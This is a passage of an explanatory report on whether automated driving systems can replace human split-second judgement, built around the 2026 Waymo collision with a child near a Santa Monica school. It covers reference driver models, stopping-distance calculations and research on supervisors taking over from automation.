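# Can human judgement be replaced in split-second driving decisions, such as avoiding a child who runs into the road?

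## The problem, the terms and the Santa Monica collision

Automated driving is the use of hardware and software to steer, brake and accelerate a road vehicle in place of a person. Engineers and regulators call the equipment an automated driving system (ADS) if it does the whole driving task within stated conditions and no human needs to watch. Waymo, owned by Google's parent company Alphabet, uses an ADS to run taxis in several American cities with nobody in the driving seat. Most driving decisions leave time to spare, but those that leave almost none are harder to hand over. The usual example is a child who runs into the road from between stopped cars about a second before the vehicle gets there. This happened to a driverless Waymo in Santa Monica, California, on 23 January 2026.

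### What happened on 24th Street

The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), a federal body that investigates transport accidents but cannot order recalls, published the fullest account so far on 3 March. According to its preliminary report, *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Collision with Student Pedestrian* (2026), a Jaguar I-Pace running Waymo's fifth-generation automated driving system had just let a passenger out at the stop sign in front of an elementary school on Pearl Street. The empty car then turned left into 24th Street and headed north. It was about 8:30 in the morning, in daylight, and conditions were clear and dry.

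Five vehicles coming the other way had queued for the stop sign. A 9-year-old girl got out of the fifth by its right rear door, moved towards its front and quickly crossed the road through the gap behind a Chevrolet Suburban. The Waymo was travelling at 17 mph. It braked but struck her near its front-right headlight. She fell, then walked to the far kerb and reported minor injuries that did not need an ambulance. She had come from the Waymo's left, so the point of impact means that she had already run across most of its width, and a car arriving a fraction of a second later might have missed her.

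The collision happened in a school zone with a 25 mph limit, about 40 feet past the end of an adjoining school zone with a 15 mph limit. A car at 17 mph covers 40 feet in 1.6 seconds, so allowing for braking, the Waymo had left the slower zone only about two seconds before it hit the child. A speed of 17 mph was well under the limit where the collision happened but would have been slightly over it in the slower zone. The NTSB has not given the car's speed in that zone.

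Early accounts put the SUV in a different position. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the federal agency that regulates vehicle safety, opened an investigation five days after the crash. In the opening document, NHTSA's *Waymo AV striking a child in the area of a school* (2026), the child runs out from behind a "double parked SUV". The NTSB, working from a school surveillance camera and the Waymo's own cameras, places the Suburban in a line of traffic waiting at a stop sign. Waymo's crash report, in the copy that appears as Platform Aeronaut's *NHTSA SGO crash report* (2026), also has the SUV in the oncoming travel lane. (NHTSA mentions several other double-parked vehicles nearby, on which the NTSB's short account is silent.)

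This correction matters because a double-parked car is an obstruction that most drivers pass with some suspicion, while a queue at a stop sign looks like ordinary traffic. A driver has to connect the queue with the school and the time of day to see that a door may open and a pupil may get out.

### What the investigators want to know

NHTSA is mainly asking whether the car "exercised appropriate caution", given that it was near a school at drop-off time with young pedestrians about. That includes how it drove before anyone could see the girl. The agency also intends to examine whether the car kept to posted speed limits and what Waymo did after the impact. Its inquiry is a preliminary evaluation, the first stage of a defect investigation, and covers an estimated 3,067 vehicles because they all use the same driving system.

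The agency's follow-up questions, which Waymo restated in its reply, give a better idea of what "caution" might mean in practice. NHTSA asked how the company maps school zones and works out the speed limit in each, how the cars detect and classify children and groups of children, and how many times each car has driven through a school zone.

The girl entered the road outside an available crosswalk and away from an on-duty crossing guard, according to preliminary police information reported in the Santa Monica Daily Press' *Federal safety board releases preliminary findings in Waymo-student collision near elementary school*. This may affect who was legally at fault, but it matters much less in judging how much caution was needed, since a careful driver near a school allows for a nine-year-old crossing in the wrong place.

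Neither agency appears to have reached a finding by mid-November 2026. The NTSB has not yet named a probable cause, and a Reuters story of 9 November, published in The Straits Times as *US opens probe into Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations* (2026), mentions the Santa Monica investigation but reports no outcome.

### Three meanings of "replacing the human"

Replacing the driver with a machine in these decisions could mean replacing the driver's reaction, the driver's judgement, or the person accountable for the result. The Santa Monica collision looks quite different depending on which is meant.

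Reaction means braking or steering after the hazard has become visible. Waymo said in *A commitment to transparency and road safety* (2026) that its system detected the girl as soon as she began to emerge and slowed the car from about 17 mph to under 6 mph before contact. Its model estimates that an attentive human driver would have hit her at 14 mph. Of these figures, the NTSB has so far published only the 17 mph. If the rest of Waymo's account is correct, the system reacted quickly and without human help.

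A driver exercises judgement about context earlier, by changing speed or position because a hazard is likely, before it can be seen. This is usually called anticipation. On 24th Street the Suburban hid the gap behind it, which engineers call an occlusion, so there was no information about the girl herself. But there were plenty of other clues: it was drop-off time, other children and a crossing guard were nearby, and the Waymo had dropped off its own passenger outside the school moments before. One careful driver might have passed the queue at 10 mph with a foot over the brake, while another might have thought 17 mph slow enough. A driver can't react to a child who is still out of sight, so the speed chosen beforehand limits what even a perfect reaction can achieve. NHTSA's question about caution concerns this choice of speed.

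Answerability is more a legal and moral matter than an engineering one. When a human driver hits a child, the police can ask why she was going at that speed, and a court can penalise her. Waymo's crash report lists the driver or operator type as "None", so NHTSA put its questions to the company. It asked for video of the 30 seconds before contact, synchronised renderings of the paths the ADS planned and the movements it predicted for other road users, and a brief explanation of the system's decision-making. Waymo's senior director of safety signed the reply. He answers for a design and a fleet, but no individual chose the car's speed of 17 mph before the collision.

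A system can take over reaction, judgement or responsibility without taking over all three. Automatic emergency braking, now common on ordinary cars, takes over part of the reaction, while the driver keeps the judgement and the responsibility. A driverless taxi takes over the reaction and the moment-to-moment judgement, and responsibility shifts to a company. Evidence that a machine brakes sooner than a person applies only to reaction.

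### Where a person can still stand

Removing the human driver moves people into other roles, and what matters in a one-second emergency is when each of them can act.

| Position | Before the child appears | In the last second | Afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Driver | Chooses speed and position | Brakes or steers | Answers to police and courts |
| Supervisor in the seat | Can overrule the system's speed | Can brake, if already watching | May share the blame with the company |
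| Remote assistant | Can advise, usually when the system sends a query | Does not steer or brake | Calls for help, guides the car |
| Designer or operator | Sets how the system drives, and where and when it runs | Has no part | Reports, repairs, answers to regulators |

Human supervisors in the driver's seat are most familiar from the testing of automated cars. NTSB's *Automated Driving Systems Investigations* covers a March 2018 crash in Tempe, Arizona, in which a test vehicle with a safety driver aboard struck a pedestrian walking a bicycle. Waymo still uses safety drivers where it isn't allowed to run cars without a driver.

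The NTSB defines remote assistance, which is easily mistaken for remote driving, as information or advice that a person elsewhere provides to a vehicle in driverless operation. At Santa Monica, an agent in Novi, Michigan, had no part in the braking, but called 911 after the collision and later gave the car directions to move to the kerb. Because such agents advise the car rather than drive it, Waymo's *Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only Crash Data to Human Benchmarks* (2023) could describe the service as running without a human driver "either in the vehicle or remotely", even though the company employs people to help its cars. Their advice can still affect safety. Eleven days before the collision, an agent wrongly told a Waymo in Austin, Texas, that the school bus in front of it had no active signals, according to Land Line's *Waymo investigated after hitting pedestrian, passing school bus* (2026).

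The engineering body SAE International sorts driving automation into levels from 0 to 5, which matter here because they determine what a human must do. Up to Level 2, a person drives. A Level 2 system can steer and control speed together, but it only assists the driver, who must watch the road. At Level 3, the system drives within its conditions, and someone in the seat must be ready for a takeover, which means resuming control when the system requests it. A Level 4 system doesn't need anyone ready to take over. It must cope with its own failures and come to a safe stop unaided, but it drives only in restricted areas or conditions. Level 5 removes that restriction. *Crash Scenarios Involving Supervised Automation (Human Factors Concerns for L2-L5)* (Espeland, 2026) explains that NHTSA's crash-reporting order treats Levels 3 to 5 as automated driving systems and Level 2 as driver assistance.

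A level describes the role that the maker designed the system to fill, not how well the system performs it. The NTSB writes only that Waymo "refers to" its system as Level 4. A Level 4 car may drive badly, and may be less safe than a Level 2 car with an alert human driver.

### The system's limits and its parts

The conditions attached to Level 4 are called the operational design domain, which is the set of roads, weather, speeds and times in which an ADS is designed to work. Waymo reported that the Santa Monica car was inside its domain, which means that the company had designed its cars to handle that kind of street at that time of day, but does not establish that 17 mph was the right speed there.

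People set the boundary of the domain and can change it. CBS News' *California DMV blocks Waymo robotaxis from freeways after construction zone incidents* reports that the state's Department of Motor Vehicles barred driverless Waymos from freeways on 11 November 2026, after they repeatedly entered construction zones. *Schools Flag Safety Incidents As Driverless Cars Enter More Cities* (Blad, 2026) reports that school districts in Austin and Atlanta asked Waymo not to offer rides at pick-up and drop-off times, after its cars repeatedly failed to stop for school buses. With a rule like this, people use their judgement about context weeks before the drive. A similar rule in Santa Monica would have kept the car off 24th Street at 8:30 on a school day.

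Inside the domain, the work of driving falls into four parts:

- Perception turns the output of cameras and other sensors into a description of the surroundings: a Suburban here, a pedestrian there.
- Prediction estimates where each road user will go next.
- The driving policy turns all of this into a choice of path and speed.
- Control carries the choice out through the steering, accelerator and brakes.

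Once the girl came into view, perception had to detect a small figure at the edge of a large vehicle, prediction had to project her path across the lane, the policy had to choose hard braking, and control had to apply it. A delay in any of the four would have reduced how much the car slowed. Before she came into view, perception had no pedestrian to detect. Whether the car slowed for the queue depended on whether prediction gave any weight to the possibility that a child might be behind the Suburban, and on how the policy handled that possibility. The two halves of the problem, reaction and anticipation, therefore use the same parts but make different demands on them, and good results on one do not guarantee good results on the other.

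The division into four parts is partly for convenience. Developers differ in how sharply they separate the parts, and some train a single model to do the work of several. Jones (2025), in *Waymo opens up about safety tech as autonomous cars face scrutiny*, reported that Waymo uses both fast- and slow-thinking AI to predict what other road users will do, and that various components work together on decisions.

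The last term is the long tail, which means the many kinds of event that are each rare but together common enough to determine how safe a driving system is. Waymo's recalls in 2026 show the variety. NHTSA's *ADS Software May Allow Vehicle to Drive onto a Flooded Roadway* (2026) is the notice for one in May. Another, which NHTSA (2026) acknowledged in June, covered 3,871 systems that might enter a closed freeway construction zone and continue at speed. CBS News reports that a power outage and a Fourth of July fireworks display have also disrupted the cars.

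A child running out from behind a parked or waiting vehicle is a familiar hazard. Learner drivers hear about it early on, and any developer of an ADS will have tested for it. The particular combination of circumstances in this collision is rare: a queue that looked like normal traffic, a tall vehicle fourth in line, a passenger getting out on the side away from the school, and a speed limit that had changed 40 feet earlier.

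## Setting the human standard: anticipation, reaction and braking

To judge whether a machine brakes as well as a person, a regulator needs an estimate of how well the person would have done. Part of that estimate is mechanics. A car travels some distance at its original speed while the driver or the ADS responds, and then more while it brakes.

### Stopping distance

Let v be the car's speed, t the response time and a the deceleration. The response time runs from the moment the hazard becomes visible until braking starts, so the car covers a distance of vt before it begins to slow. It then needs v/a seconds to come to rest. Because its speed falls evenly from v to zero, the car averages v/2 over that time and covers v²/2a. Adding the two distances gives the stopping distance d:

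d = vt + v²/2a

The table assumes a response time of one second and a deceleration of 8 m/s², which is hard braking on a dry road.

| Speed | Covered while responding | Covered while braking | Stopping distance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 mph | 4.5 m | 1.2 m | 5.7 m |
| 15 mph | 6.7 m | 2.8 m | 9.5 m |
| 17 mph | 7.6 m | 3.6 m | 11.2 m |
| 25 mph | 11.2 m | 7.8 m | 19.0 m |

At these speeds the car travels farther before braking begins than during braking, and braking distance becomes the longer of the two only above about 36 mph. On a school street, then, a quick response matters more than good brakes. Driving more slowly shortens both distances, and braking distance is proportional to the square of the speed.

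If the hazard is closer than the stopping distance, the car reaches it at a speed u given by u² = v² − 2a(D − vt), where D is the distance to the hazard. If D is 9.5 metres, the driver in the table stops just in time from 15 mph, but from 17 mph, with the same reaction time, hits the hazard at almost 12 mph. A braking car loses most of its speed in the last few metres, so a small difference in approach speed can become a large difference in impact speed.

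### How long people take to respond

Researchers have mostly measured human reactions in controlled experiments, by timing how quickly people respond to a sound or a brake light when told to do so. Waymo's *Benchmarking AV Safety* argues that these measurements apply poorly to public roads, where people do not always follow instructions and it is often unclear when to start timing. According to the company, the measurements tend to be longer than real reaction times when danger develops fast, and shorter when it develops slowly.

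*Measuring Surprise in the Wild* (Dinparastdjadid, Supeene and Engström, 2023) summarises a different way of timing drivers' reactions, which Engström and colleagues proposed. A driver always expects something to happen next, for instance that the car in front will keep going. Timing starts when the first evidence against that expectation appears. Evidence then accumulates, and the driver acts once there is enough. A sudden event provides that evidence almost at once, whereas a car drifting slowly out of its lane provides it gradually.

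Measurements of human drivers fit this picture reasonably well. Schumann, Engström and colleagues (2026) compared several sets of measurements in *Active inference as a model of collision avoidance behavior in human drivers*. When a car in front brakes, people respond sooner the closer they are following, and the relation is roughly linear. In a simulator at the University of Leeds, an oncoming car steered into the participant's lane, and people took about 3.5 to 4.5 seconds from the start of that movement to brake or steer. They had reason to wait, because the oncoming driver might have corrected the error, and for much of the time it was unclear which side of the road would be free.

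A child who comes out from behind an SUV is near the other extreme, because the evidence arrives all at once and leaves little doubt that the driver should brake. A model built on surprise should therefore give the human driver a fairly short response time. That counts against any suspicion that Waymo chose the method to make people look slow.

Anticipation also affects reaction, since a driver who half expects a child is less surprised by one. A simulator study in Guelph, Canada, offers some evidence of this. Its 52 participants each faced three conflicts in which a car turned right into their lane without yielding. Response times and collision rates changed significantly between repetitions, which indicated that people had begun to anticipate the conflict, so Schumann and colleagues used only each person's first response.

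### Slowing down before there is anything to see

Psychologists call the ability to spot trouble early hazard perception. They commonly test it by showing people film taken from a driver's seat and recording how soon they notice a developing danger. Experienced drivers generally do better than novices, and Britain's driving test has included a hazard perception test since 2002. But these tests mostly measure noticing, and a driver who does well in one may still notice a school without slowing down outside it.

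A hidden child's safety depends on how much drivers slow down. *Collision Avoidance Effectiveness of an Automated Driving System* (Scanlon, Kusano and colleagues, 2022) describes the best drivers as people who anticipate a collision, act early to keep out of conflicts, and brake or steer well if one still arises. A conflict here is a situation that calls for urgent braking or steering. The paper's examples of early action include keeping enough distance from the car in front, obeying the speed limit and "managing occlusions". This describes a good driver well enough, but it doesn't give the speed in miles per hour that a reference driver model needs.

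### The driver in UN Regulation 157

The best-known official attempt at such a model comes from the United Nations body that harmonises vehicle rules. Its Regulation 157 covers automated lane keeping, a Level 3 function. *The Application of Driver Models in the Safety Assessment of Autonomous Vehicles* (2023), a survey, explains that the system must perform at least as well as a "careful and competent" human driver could. The phrase is also used elsewhere in law, but for this regulation it has to be turned into a model that a computer can run.

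Engineers choose scenarios that are likely to occur in the system's operational design domain and simulate the reference driver in each to find which crashes that driver avoids. The automated system should do better than the reference driver.

Regulation 157 comes with two driver models. One, of Japanese origin, brakes after a reaction time. The other, the Fuzzy Safety Model, checks the distances ahead and to the side and calculates how hard to brake using fuzzy logic, which allows a situation to be partly safe. *A Diversity Analysis of Safety Metrics Comparing Vehicle Performance* (2023) explains that this model imitates defensive driving by slowing gently early on to avoid harsh braking later.

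In these tests, gentle early braking is a response to a vehicle in plain view, although it looks like anticipation. The regulation originally covered motorway driving below 60 km/h without lane changes, and a later version raised the maximum speed to 130 km/h. The typical test is a cut-in, in which a car from the next lane moves into the gap ahead. The reference driver can see that car the whole time. Motorways have no school drop-offs, so neither model had to account for a child who might be hidden behind an SUV.

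Scanlon and colleagues add that a fixed reaction time is a poor guide even to how quickly people react. How long people take to react and how sharply they brake both depend on how fast the danger approaches. The moment from which to measure reaction time also differs between scenarios.

### NIEON and the fatal crashes in Chandler

Waymo therefore built its own reference driver for city streets, called NIEON (non-impaired, with eyes always on the conflict). This imaginary driver is never drunk, sleepy or looking at a phone. Scanlon and colleagues, all four of them at Waymo, acknowledge that no real person is this consistently attentive.

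In a test, Waymo's own system drives the simulated car until the conflict begins. Analysts follow written guidelines for each type of scenario to mark when the surprising evidence starts and ends. A statistical model that Waymo fitted to recordings of real driving converts this interval into a single response time. NIEON then takes over and brakes, with or without swerving. Its deceleration builds at 30 m/s³ to a maximum of 8.3 m/s², so it reaches full braking in under 0.3 seconds. These values come from human crashes and near-crashes.

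Scanlon and colleagues used NIEON to re-examine all 107 fatal collisions in Chandler, Arizona, between 2008 and 2017. An outside engineering firm reconstructed 91 of them from police reports, photographs and other records. After the researchers excluded some crashes, such as those involving heavy vehicles or roads with speed limits above 45 mph, 72 remained. The Waymo system replaced the vehicle that initiated the crash in 52 simulations and the vehicle that had to respond in 39. It avoided every collision in the first group because it did not make the original driver's mistake.

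Responding to conflicts was harder. In three of the 39 cases, another vehicle hit the car from behind, and nothing the car did could have helped. Waymo's system avoided 20 of the other 36 without any urgent manoeuvre. In the remaining 16, where emergency responses could be compared, Waymo's system prevented 12 collisions (75%) and NIEON prevented 10 (62.5%). Waymo's system reduced the estimated risk of serious injury by 93%, and NIEON reduced it by 84%.

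A difference of two crashes is weak evidence, and both were at intersections. Seven of the 16 conflicts involved pedestrians, cyclists or head-on traffic, and Waymo's system and NIEON both avoided all seven. The study therefore contains no evidence that Waymo's system is better than an attentive human at avoiding pedestrians. It does give some evidence that the system responds sooner, because earlier response was the main cause of its advantage, and NIEON had not begun to brake or swerve in three of the six collisions it failed to prevent. Waymo ran the tests in its own simulator, although it deliberately assumed slow processing by its own system.

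Waymo's system prevented 20 collisions without urgent action and 12 by emergency manoeuvres, which suggests that much of the safety comes from early, unhurried driving decisions. But the 20 cases are not good evidence about hidden children either. Scanlon and colleagues attribute them to the system perceiving the other party's behaviour early enough to take gentle action, which it can't do while a child is hidden from its sensors.

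NIEON does not capture differences in this kind of skill, because it starts each conflict in the position and at the speed that Waymo's system chose. In one of the Chandler reconstructions, the original driver was travelling just below the speed limit when another vehicle turned left across the road. NIEON started at the Waymo's speed, which was the limit, and had a slightly higher risk of serious injury than the driver in the real, fatal crash. The comparison does not include a human driver who might have approached more slowly.

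### ReD, a driver that replans

Waymo's newer reference driver, ReD (short for Reference Driver), is the model that Schumann and colleagues published in *Nature Communications* in June 2026. Four of the seven worked at Waymo and the rest at Delft University of Technology, which received Waymo money for part of the research. The model applies active inference, a theory from neuroscience on which living things act so as to keep surprise low over time. In practice, the simulated driver repeats a cycle of five steps:

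1. Perception. The driver does not know the distance or speed of another vehicle directly, but sees the angle that it fills in the field of view and how fast that angle grows, an effect known as looming. For a vehicle of width W at distance x, closing at speed s, the angle is roughly W/x and grows at roughly Ws/x². At twice the distance, looming is only a quarter as strong. Below a threshold the driver cannot detect it.
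2. Prediction. The driver holds many slightly different guesses about the other vehicle and projects each into the future. Futures in which the other driver obeys the rules carry more weight until the evidence goes against them. Without this bias, the simulated driver would take needless evasive action in ordinary traffic.
3. Surprise. The model scores how unsuitable the driver's current plan has become, and adds up the scores over time. Until the total reaches a threshold, the driver keeps to the plan.
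4. Replanning. The driver then considers a limited number of new plans, each a sequence of braking, accelerating and steering. The limit stands for the fact that people cannot think through every option under time pressure. Moving the right foot between pedals costs 0.2 seconds.
5. Choice. The driver takes the plan with the lowest "expected free energy". This score falls when a plan promises what the driver wants, such as keeping up speed, staying in lane and not hitting anything, and also when the plan would yield useful information. The driver carries out the first action, and the cycle begins again.

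In one published simulation, a driver is following another car at 15 m/s (about 34 mph), 1.5 seconds behind, when the car in front brakes hard. The driver takes 0.6 seconds to perceive the braking, another 0.6 to build up enough surprise to react, and 0.2 to move to the brake pedal, for a total response time of 1.4 seconds. At the shorter gaps simulated, the model's response time is about one second.

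Schumann and colleagues tested the model in three situations. They adjusted its settings by hand using two of them, the braking car and the Leeds experiment with the oncoming car, then applied it unchanged to the Guelph intersection. Its median response times there were generally within 0.2 seconds of the human ones. This was a fair test because they had not used the Guelph data to set up the model, but it involved only 26 human responses in each of two variants.

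The model also reproduces human failure. At Leeds most people collided with the oncoming car when it came straight at them at a middling angle, apparently because they could not tell which way to go. ReD collided in 82.3% of its runs. When the researchers let it consider ten times as many plans, the figure fell to 51.6%. Removing the wait for surprise to build up let it avoid every collision in the harder Guelph variant, which often defeated people. (A faster response did not always help. In one Leeds variant the hasty version braked to a halt too soon, and could no longer steer out of the way.)

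This makes ReD a good description of how attentive people behave, but Waymo presents it as a benchmark for a "careful, competent human driver", which is a different standard. Most of the Leeds participants crashed in the middling case. An ADS that crashed there just as often would match the model, but nobody would want to call it competent. A regulator could still use ReD as a minimum and ask for better performance wherever faster planning would obviously save people.

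Schumann, Engström and colleagues (2025) report in a preprint that small changes to most of ReD's settings have little effect, but that two settings are critical: the rate at which surprise builds up and how much weight the driver gives to avoiding a collision. Moderate changes to the first can shift response times a great deal. Outsiders can check this because the code is open for research, including benchmarking in published research. A safety reviewer who receives a ReD result for a single crash should also ask for results under nearby settings.

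### Would an attentive human have hit her at 14 mph?

Waymo attributed its 14 mph estimate to "our peer-reviewed model" but did not name the model, which seems likely to be NIEON. The statement gives no response times or distances, so outsiders cannot rerun the comparison. It does give an approach speed of 17 mph and impact speeds of under 6 mph for the Waymo and 14 mph for the human, and simple arithmetic shows what these imply.

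The following calculation is illustrative and does not reconstruct the collision. It assumes that both cars approach at 17 mph (7.6 m/s), reach full braking of 8 m/s² instantly and hit the child at the same point on the road. It treats "under 6 mph" as exactly 6 mph and ignores the child's own movement.

Under these assumptions, slowing from 17 to 6 mph takes 3.16 metres, and slowing from 17 to 14 mph takes 1.16. The Waymo must therefore have started braking two metres sooner than the hypothetical human. A car at 17 mph covers that distance in about 0.26 seconds, which is the entire claimed advantage in reaction time. It still matters, because a car at 14 mph has more than five times the kinetic energy of the same car at 6 mph.

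Only the difference between the two response times can be worked out from the speeds, so one of them has to be a guess. If the ADS took 0.3 seconds, the human took 0.56, and the child came into view about 5.4 metres ahead. The table shows the results for this ADS response time and two slower ones. Its last two columns give the highest speed, to the nearest half mile an hour, from which each driver could have stopped before reaching her.

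| ADS response | Human response | Child first visible at | Human could stop from | ADS could stop from |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.30 s | 0.56 s | 5.4 m | 13 mph | 16 mph |
| 0.50 s | 0.76 s | 7.0 m | 13.5 mph | 16.5 mph |
| 0.74 s | 1.00 s | 8.8 m | 14 mph | 16.5 mph |

On any of these guesses, the slower human would have stopped in time from 12 mph. With the shortest distance, she would have needed about 4.8 of the 5.4 metres. Driving 5 mph slower would therefore have helped more than the machine's quarter-second advantage, because it would have prevented the collision rather than just made it less severe. The ADS could apparently have stopped from 16 mph, only 1 mph below its actual speed, and with more room to spare from 15 mph, the limit in the school zone it had just left. The inputs are too rough to rely on that 1 mph margin.

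A driver can also anticipate without slowing, by moving a foot over the brake. When Schumann and colleagues removed the pedal delay from ReD, it braked about 0.2 seconds sooner. If the imaginary human's response time includes a similar delay for moving a foot to the brake, a driver travelling at the same 17 mph with a foot already there would have hit the child at under 9 mph, and most of the machine's advantage in reaction time would have disappeared.

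Real brakes take a moment to build up force, but if both cars have the same delay, the quarter-second difference hardly changes. Weaker braking of 7 m/s² would increase it to 0.30 seconds. The girl's movement probably strengthens the case for a lower speed, since she had nearly cleared the Waymo's path. A car that had slowed earlier would also have been farther away when she ran out, but the calculation leaves this out because a child might just as well have run out a moment later.

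The quarter of a second also shows how much the estimate depends on the choice of model. It is barely larger than the 0.2-second mismatch between ReD and the Guelph drivers, which counts as a close fit in behavioural research, and people differ by more than that. The claim that an attentive human would have hit her at 14 mph therefore sounds more precise than it is, and Waymo would do better to publish a range. Still, the machine quite plausibly reacted sooner than most people would have.

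### Koopman's objection

Phil Koopman, an engineer who has worked on the safety of self-driving cars for about 30 years, thinks Waymo used the wrong comparison. In *Is a Robotaxi Crash Really "Unavoidable"?*, which he wrote about a week after the collision, he argues that the car should be compared with a careful and competent driver who adjusts to visible risks. NIEON covers only what happens once the child can be seen, so it doesn't test whether the car should already have been driving more cautiously. Koopman considers a child running out among stopped cars a normal event at school dropoff.

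He makes a similar point about a robotaxi from Zoox, another operator, which struck the opening door of a parked car on 17 January. Zoox said that contact was unavoidable. Koopman replies that a human who had just watched somebody park in a busy shopping street might have expected the door to open, and slowed down or moved over. He doesn't claim to know whether this was the situation there, or whether the Waymo had adapted its driving to the school. He assumes that companies tell the most favourable story they can, so he doesn't assume anything in their favour that they haven't said.

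The arithmetic supports his point. The 14 mph figure is calculated for a human driver who also approached at 17 mph, so the comparison cannot show whether that speed was too fast.

Waymo has a case. To find out whether one driver reacts better than another, a researcher should start both from the same position, as Scanlon and colleagues did. They acknowledged that NIEON does not account for managing occlusions, and that judging how well a system avoids conflicts would need a further reference model. Driving at 17 mph was also not obviously careless, since the limit at that point was 25. Koopman relied on the early report of a double-parked SUV, which the NTSB has since corrected, and he gives no figure for the speed a careful driver would have chosen. But these points do not justify Waymo's claim about the "fully attentive human driver", since an attentive person on a school street may well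 slow down before a child appears.

Waymo now says that ReD can model proactive avoidance, showing how a competent driver anticipates risks and stays out of conflicts. If so, it would supply what NIEON leaves out. The claim has some basis, because ReD builds on an earlier model from Engström and colleagues that dealt with driving around occlusions. The part of ReD that assigns value to information is meant for such situations, where a driver might slow down or change position to see past a van.

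The published tests do not go that far, and ReD as published does not answer Koopman's point. All three tests involve another vehicle that is in view, and removing the value of information made no significant difference to how the driver avoided it. In the braking test, the driver's desired speed is the speed at which the simulation starts. Schumann and colleagues also list two limits that are directly relevant to 24th Street. Looming works for objects straight ahead, so the model needs another way to represent how people detect sideways movement, such as a pedestrian stepping into the road. It also needs a better way of reasoning about several road users hidden behind an obstruction.

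An answer would require a reference driver that chooses its own speed. The simulation would have to begin well before the queue, with the school, the crossing guard and the other children in view, and the simulated driver would have to allow for people it cannot see. Engineers who write rules for occlusions work in the opposite direction, starting from the gap where a child could emerge and calculating a speed from it. Someone would also need to record how fast drivers pass schools at drop-off time and decide which of them count as careful, because matching the average would not be good enough if most parents pass at 20 mph.

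## Testing a human supervisor in the driving seat

Until engineers can show that an ADS approaches a school as a careful person would, an obvious precaution is to keep someone in the driving seat to supervise the system and step in when it makes a mistake. Safety drivers do this in testing, and any driver must do it at Level 2. In a split-second emergency, this helps only if someone who is not driving can spot the system's error and correct it within a second or two.

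### Why watching gets harder as the machine improves

The psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge explained the difficulty in her 1983 paper "Ironies of Automation", which was mainly about industrial plants. Designers automate a task because they consider people unreliable, but they leave people the parts they could not automate. They also ask the operator to check that the automatic system is working. People do this badly because even a motivated person cannot stay attentive for much more than half an hour when almost nothing happens. The operator's skill also fades from lack of use. When the operator has to intervene, conditions are usually abnormal and the task requires extra skill.

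Suppose, for illustration, that a car makes one dangerous error every ten hours. Someone who supervises it for an hour each working day can expect an error every two weeks, so she has good reason to watch the road. If engineers reduce the rate to one error every 5,000 hours, she can expect to wait about 20 years. Over many uneventful trips in between, she learns that looking away does no harm.

Human-factors researchers call the result automation complacency. In its final report on the Tempe crash, the NTSB reviewed studies that had found it in air traffic control, aviation crashes and the grounding of a passenger ship. People detect a system's failures less well when the failures are rare. The board summarized research on monitoring automation by saying that "humans are very poor at this task". Findings on ordinary drivers are less consistent. *Effect of Partially Automated Driving on Mental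 Workload, Visual Behavior and Engagement* (Vasta and Biondi, 2025) describes the literature on partial automation as mixed, including on whether it leaves drivers with an unsuitable mental workload.

A better machine also leaves fewer errors to catch, so the car can become safer even if its supervisor gets worse at catching them. But a safety reviewer can't treat the machine and the supervisor as independent layers of protection, because a supervisor who catches nine errors in ten on an unreliable prototype may catch a much smaller share on a more reliable finished product.

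### The steps of a takeover

To take over in an emergency, the supervisor has to notice that something is wrong, look at the right part of the road, realise that the car will not deal with it, and then brake or steer. An ordinary driver goes through most of these steps too, but she doesn't have to work out whether the car is about to act, because she knows it will do nothing unless she makes it.

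Zhang and colleagues (2019) pooled 129 studies of how long drivers take to resume control from an automated system, with 4,556 participants and 520 average times. The mean was 2.72 seconds, and the averages ranged from 0.69 to 19.79 seconds. In Level 2 studies, where people were supposed to be watching the road, the mean was 2.14 seconds. Almost all the experiments used simulators, and only five used a real car.

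The researchers also compared conditions within the same studies, which gives a better idea of what speeds people up or slows them down:

| Circumstance | Change in mean takeover time |
|---|---|
| More time available before the hazard | +1.35 s |
| Holding a phone or other device | +1.33 s |
| Eyes closed beforehand | +1.19 s |
| Receiving a takeover request, compared with none | −0.58 s |
| Being able to anticipate the request | −0.54 s |
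| Taking over for the second time | −1.00 s |
| Sound or vibration, compared with a visual signal alone | −1.41 s |

(The figures for closed eyes, anticipation and type of signal come from five or fewer studies each.)

People evidently take longer when they have more time, so 2.72 seconds is not a fixed human limit. Zhang and colleagues found a mean of 2.25 seconds in urgent situations, but they counted a situation as urgent if the driver had up to eight seconds before a collision, which is much longer than a driver has when a child runs out. At 17 mph a car covers 17 metres in 2.25 seconds, about twice the longest distance at which the Santa Monica girl is likely to have come into view. Most of these experiments also stopped timing when the driver first pressed the brake or turned the wheel, so a short takeover time doesn't mean that the driver avoided the hazard.

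Averages also hide slow individuals. When the mean takeover time was longer, times also tended to vary more between people (a correlation of 0.82), so an operator who plans for the average supervisor will be least prepared for the situations that people find hardest.

Some evidence suggests that people can be quicker on real roads. *Towards Safe and Comfortable Vehicle Control Transitions*, a systematic review, includes 1,143 takeovers from four vehicle manufacturers. The manufacturers' averages ranged from 0.83 to 3.10 seconds, and the reviewers calculate an overall mean of 1.14 seconds. In that time, a car travelling at 17 mph would go 8.7 metres before its supervisor acted. On the most favourable of the earlier guesses about 24th Street, she would have touched the brake at about the moment of impact.

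Warnings help, although researchers disagree about how much. *Systematic review and meta analysis of take over time from automated driving*, which covers 51 studies, associates takeover alerts with a 64.7% reduction in takeover time, a far larger effect than the 0.58 seconds in the earlier meta-analysis. But the system must first detect that it needs help, so it cannot warn the supervisor about a child it has failed to recognise.

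The last step, acting, also suffers. When people steer for themselves, their eyes continuously guide their hands. *Hazard perception in manual and hands-off Level 2 driving* describes an experiment by Navarro and colleagues in which automatic steering broke this link. Participants looked farther ahead while the car steered, but when they took over to avoid an obstacle, they drove less steadily and came closer to a collision than people who had been steering all along.

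### Drivers who watched and still crashed

Researchers at Volvo Cars tested whether making sure that the supervisor watches the road would solve most of this problem. *Automation Expectation Mismatch* (Victor, Tivesten and colleagues, 2018) reports three experiments on a track near Gothenburg with 106 drivers, 76 of whom took part in the two experiments most relevant here. These 76 supervised a highly reliable system for half an hour. They received instructions about what it could not do, including deal with objects in the lane, and reminders whenever they looked away for too long.

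*Driver conflict response during supervised automation* (Pipkorn, Victor and colleagues, 2021) later used video of the same 76 people to time each step of their response. A safety driver in the back seat imitated the automation, keeping a constant gap behind another car at up to 70 km/h. At the end of the half-hour, a garbage bag or a stationary inflatable car lay ahead. Participants could first see it from the crest of a hill, 11 seconds before they would reach it. The car in front then blocked their view until it swerved out of the lane, with about three seconds to go. The test car neither braked nor gave a warning.

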